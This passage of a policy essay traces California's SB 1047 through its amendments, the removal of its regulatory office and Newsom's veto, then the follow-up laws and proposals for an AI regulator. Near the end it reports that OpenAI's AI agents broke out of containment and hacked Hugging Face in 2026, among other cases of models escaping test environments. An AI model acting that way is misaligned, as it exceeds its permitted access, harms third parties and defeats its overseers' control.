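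The final text left some room for mission creep. Legislators kept the catch-all category of "other grave harms," which Anthropic had asked them to delete, and the instruction to read the act liberally. They also dropped the express rule limiting injunctions to cases of harm or imminent threat. The enrolled bill simply listed "injunctive or declaratory relief" among the remedies. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, this brought the bill closer to existing California law, under which a court grants an injunction only against acts that threaten irreparable injury.

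Under the amendments, the Attorney General could no longer seek a civil penalty based on training costs unless a violation had caused harm or created an imminent risk to public safety. This weakened the threat that could have backed an informal request. Mowshowitz did not directly address the argument about the Attorney General, but called the remaining option, an injunction, "a high bar to clear."

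But his summary makes the penalties look narrower than they were. He wrote that the Attorney General could fine a developer whose violation caused or materially enabled critical harm. The bill required only bodily harm, theft or "harm to property," with no minimum amount. A developer whose violation led to a modest loss could have faced a penalty of 10 percent of its computing costs.

The Attorney General would still have had to prove a violation, and the safety duties concerned mass casualties and comparable disasters. A biased AI tutor would not have breached them. A tutor that gave a child bomb-making instructions easily available elsewhere would not have breached them either, because the bill excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find. The Attorney General would have found it hard to win a case about schooling, though a company might have changed its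 product to avoid defending one.

Ball's own theory also gives less reason to worry about the Attorney General than about the Division. The Attorney General has plenty of cases to pursue under other laws, which fits Ball's preference for leaving narrow interventions to law enforcement.

### Why legislators removed the Division

The bill's supporters gave two public explanations for removing the Division, and neither mentioned mission creep or capture. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, cited "excessive institutional overhead." Wiener said in a press release that the Attorney General had always been responsible for enforcement and that the amendment streamlined the regulatory structure. Both are complaints about cost or duplication, which could apply to an office that never grew and was never captured.

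Saving public money does not convincingly explain the Division's removal by itself. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported in August that California faced a massive budget deficit, which would have made any new office harder to defend. But developers' fees were supposed to cover the Division's costs, and the amended bill had no fees. According to the California Legislature's floor analysis, the Board and the new regulations would cost the General Fund an "unknown but potentially significant amount." The analysis included a similar warning about the cost of the Attorney General's work.

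Anthropic's letter is better evidence of what influenced legislators. Within about three weeks of receiving it, they had dropped the Division, given responsibility for the thresholds to the agency Anthropic named, and adopted Anthropic's $10 million figure for fine-tuning. They also removed the references to perjury and a rule on uniform pricing that Anthropic opposed. They rejected other requests, including one to extend the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was behind many of the amendments, and the close match between the letter and the changes supports this.

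The letter raised the worry about a political agenda with the committee, but it also gave legislators a different reason to abolish the Division, which was that narrower enforcement would leave it without a purpose. It is not clear from their votes which reason persuaded them. Mowshowitz wrote that Tyler Cowen, Ball and Anthropic "all got their wish." They did, but that doesn't show that Ball's essay contributed to the outcome.

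The amendments abolished the new office and gave its main powers to existing ones. They also made the audit rules binding and brought the audits forward, which suggests that legislators were not afraid of officials in general. Legislators worried about overhead might have abolished the office too, but the change also addressed Ball's concern, since he thought the danger came from employing people to do nothing except regulate AI.

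## The veto and the laws that followed

### What critics still objected to

Removing the Division narrowly won Anthropic over. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Newsom in an August 21 letter that the company thought the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain (Anthropic, 2024).

Some of Amodei's remaining worries were about where the Division's powers had gone. He was uneasy about the new binding rules for auditors because the audits would cover a loosely worded duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid harm. Developers would have to undergo the audits but would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations. Amodei thought this would probably not lead to unnecessary enforcement before any harm occurred, but feared that poor implementation could draw audits away from the bill's core safety concerns. He also called the Attorney General's power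 to seek injunctions "a vector for overreach."

If the bill became law, Amodei wanted the government to keep "a laser focus on catastrophic risks" and "resist the temptation to commandeer SB 1047's provisions to accomplish unrelated goals." The worry about mission creep thus remained even after the Division was gone. But Amodei thought a judicious executive branch could manage the risk, whereas Ball had argued that political incentives would erode good intentions. Amodei also did not object to regulation growing, and thought more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once people knew which safety practices worked.

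Ball still opposed the bill. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, an article for the news site Pirate Wires, he wrote that the bill's basic structure had not changed, because "unelected bureaucrats" would still set "nebulous" safety guidelines. He expected those guidelines to be incompatible with open-source models. His prediction was about how officials would do their original job, not about their taking on a new one. The bill only required developers to consider the guidance, although a developer that ignored it might have struggled to prove reasonable care in court.

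In the article, Ball mainly criticized the bill's backers. He argued that Wiener had listened too much to effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement in which many people fear an AI catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of that movement. Ball added that people who help write a law are "often well-positioned for a bureaucratic or other gatekeeping role" in enforcing it.

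One of the bill's backers might have filled the Board's seat for an AI safety specialist, but that was only one of nine seats. This kind of capture is also hard to reconcile with Ball's earlier account, because people preoccupied with catastrophe had little reason to care about AI tutors and would probably have kept the regulator on its original subject.

Ball also repeated an allegation about Dan Hendrycks, who led the Center for AI Safety and had co-founded the security company Gray Swan. Pirate Wires (2024) had reported on July 19 that Gray Swan's tools seemed well placed to supply the auditing data that SB 1047 would require. Six days later, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company denied that it was, or would become, a compliance auditor. Hendrycks also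 announced this decision on X, according to Fortune (2024). Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to him, valued the stake at about $20 million.

Giving up the stake removed the personal conflict. In any case, the allegation was about who had shaped the bill, not about an interest group gaining control of the officials who would carry it out.

### Letters from Congress and business groups

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7, while the bill still included the Division, but she did not mention the office (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that the science of AI safety was too immature to support the bill's requirements, and that the bill largely ignored "demonstrable" risks such as misinformation, discrimination and job losses.

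Eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, made similar points to Newsom on August 15. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) reported their complaint that the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios." This is nearly the reverse of the mission-creep objection, because they faulted the bill for leaving out questions such as bias and jobs, which Ball feared an office for catastrophic risk would drift into. However, they asked Newsom to veto the bill, not to expand the regulator's role.

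Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) did raise capture four days later, in a letter to the Assembly Speaker, Robert Rivas. Responding to the common reassurance that only a few large firms would have to comply, they saw a "real danger that these firms can influence regulatory processes to protect their power." This is plausible, because a handful of rich companies with the same regulator can organize more easily than thousands of small ones. But they gave the concern only one sentence and did not say which process the firms would influence. They suggested finding ways for small firms to comply with the same requirements as large ones, which could have meant a law that covered more companies.

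In a letter dated August 22, 2024 (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature, said it would duplicate federal work, and warned that it would discourage small businesses from using open-source models. The letter contains no argument about an agency's growth or capture.

On August 27, eight trade associations and policy groups raised a concern closer to Ball's in a letter that appears in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). They objected that the Government Operations Agency could revise the definition of a covered model. They also thought it nearly impossible to calculate the "average market price" of cloud computing, because large customers negotiate their own discounts. They concluded that developers would be "subject to regulatory whim."

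The second point was somewhat valid for a developer who spent close to $100 million, but not for one who spent a tenth of that on a new model, far below the fixed dollar floor. The groups were also complaining that the rules were unpredictable, and they gave no reason to think officials would keep extending them.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) gave four main reasons:

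- The bill singled out models by cost and computing power instead of actual risk. Smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security."
- It took no account of whether someone was using a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.
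- The technology was changing quickly, and regulation had to keep pace with it.
- The bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

He also worried about curtailing innovation, and pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

In his veto message, Newsom mentioned the Board once, in a sentence describing what the bill would create, and did not criticize it. He did not raise mission creep or regulatory capture. His silence does not prove that the objection had no influence on him, since a governor can leave reasons out of a public message and the Division had been removed from the bill six weeks earlier. But critics cannot cite the message as support for the objection.

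His first two reasons favor a broader approach than the bill's. A regulator that followed them would have had to consider small models as well as large ones, and how people used AI in places such as schools and hospitals. In Ball's hypothetical, the employee reached those questions only after years of political favors.

On the day of the veto, Newsom also signed SB 896, which required an existing agency, the state's Office of Emergency Services, to expand its assessment of the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. The Governor of California (2024) announced that the office, which was already studying energy, would move on to water and then communications. This expanded the office's remit, but elected officials ordered the expansion openly and kept it to the original subject.

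Ball wanted the veto but disliked Newsom's reasoning. In October 2024, on the Lawfare podcast *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), he called the veto message "very confusing." He agreed with Newsom that thresholds were a problem. OpenAI's new o1 models led several benchmarks by using more computing power when answering questions, but they did not appear to meet the bill's training threshold.

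Ball worried about separate AI rules for "every conceivable use," from dentistry to plumbing. He preferred to start from existing law and add to it only when experience revealed a gap, as it had in some states with malicious deepfakes. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who hosted the discussion, thought that regulating sector by sector was the only realistic future. Lawyers who use AI, for example, already have a duty not to cite invented cases. In June Ball had feared that a model regulator would gradually begin policing how AI was used, but by October he was worried that the Governor might regulate uses from the start.

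Kevin Frazier, the other law professor on the podcast, raised a concern closer to regulatory capture. He thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had played an "outsized role" in shaping the bill, and that legislators had given too much weight to whether these companies approved. Abolishing the Division did not address that influence.

### SB 53 and its first year

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law exactly a year after the veto. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report on each new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, but the law does not prescribe what the plan must achieve.

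SB 53 created no dedicated regulator. Developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier draft let the Attorney General use regulations to change which developers the law covered. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), legislators deleted that power in the final weeks. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend changes every year from 2027. Only the Legislature can adopt them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

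This answers Ball's complaint about thresholds much more fully than the dollar floor of August 2024 did, because no official can now bring a new class of companies under the law. It is unclear whether his complaint caused the change. The committee said only that the late changes responded to "opposition concerns," and those changes also lowered penalties and removed mandatory audits. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. The rule that protects companies from an expanding agency may therefore be partly a result of that lobbying.

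SB 53 faced an early test in 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. State officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This was partly because late amendments had limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm, so a developer's loss of control over a model counted only if it led to death or injury. Wiener said Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

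Officials had an alarming case and an obvious reason to stretch their mandate, but they read it narrowly. This is only weak evidence against Ball's prediction. The Office of Emergency Services is busy with fires and earthquakes, unlike the underemployed specialist office he described, and the wording of the law left little room for a broader reading.

Newsom responded on September 18 with an executive order. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reported that he had told state agencies to develop safety regulations, two years after vetoing tougher rules. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), the order called for recommendations on mandatory independent checks, auditors working inside AI companies, shutdown mechanisms and wider incident reporting. It also sped up two new laws on auditing. One sets up a voluntary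 system of state-approved verifiers and the other sets up a registry of AI auditors, but neither requires developers to be audited.

The Government Operations Agency published its recommendations on November 18. The agency wants the state to write baseline standards for all AI companies and to require independent testing throughout a model's development and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under its recommendations, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

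Some of these powers go well beyond SB 1047, which left shutdowns to the courts and had no such cap. A critic might also point out that the Government Operations Agency, which would have inherited the Division's main powers, was recommending more power for the state. But Newsom had asked it to, four outside experts advised it, and it was responding to a series of real incidents in which models escaped their test environments. The recommendations also stay close to catastrophic risk.

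Two predictions from the debate over Ball's essay look fairly accurate in light of this. One of his readers expected that, without a small regulator in place, politicians would turn to something broader after a scandal. Ball expected governments to create new powers quickly if AI proved dangerous. The speed is still uncertain because the recommendations are not law. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, unless they pass by a two-thirds vote as urgent measures.

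*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research organization, treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. It argues that California should ensure companies report enough information about serious incidents. The list of contributors also shows how small this field is. Ball advised on the report and now works at OpenAI. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services. If companies were to capture a regulator through recruitment, they might start with moves like these, but any effort to staff a public office with people who understand the technology would start the same way.

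### Proposals for a dedicated regulator

Other proposals would give AI its own regulator. In January, the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot measure that would create a seven-member AI Safety Commission. The commission would set the capability threshold that helps determine which companies it regulates. It could issue and revoke annual certifications, delay some expansions of a company's AI capabilities, and impose fines of up to 20 percent of a company's California revenue. Companies would cover its costs, likely tens of millions of dollars a year, through registration fees and annual assessments.

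The Division would have had far less power than the commission. The commission would also deal with more subjects from the start, since companies would have to submit plans covering job losses as well as safety and loss of human control. The measure had not become law by mid-November 2026, two weeks after the election, when Moses listed the state's AI safety laws.

New York and Illinois have joined California in passing laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services that would assess large developers and report on them every year. The office is closer to the Division than anything in California law, and its record may eventually offer some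 of the evidence that the vetoed SB 1047 could not.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill that would go further, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing program for advanced AI in the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing such a system unless they took part. No version of SB 1047 would have let the Division block a release.
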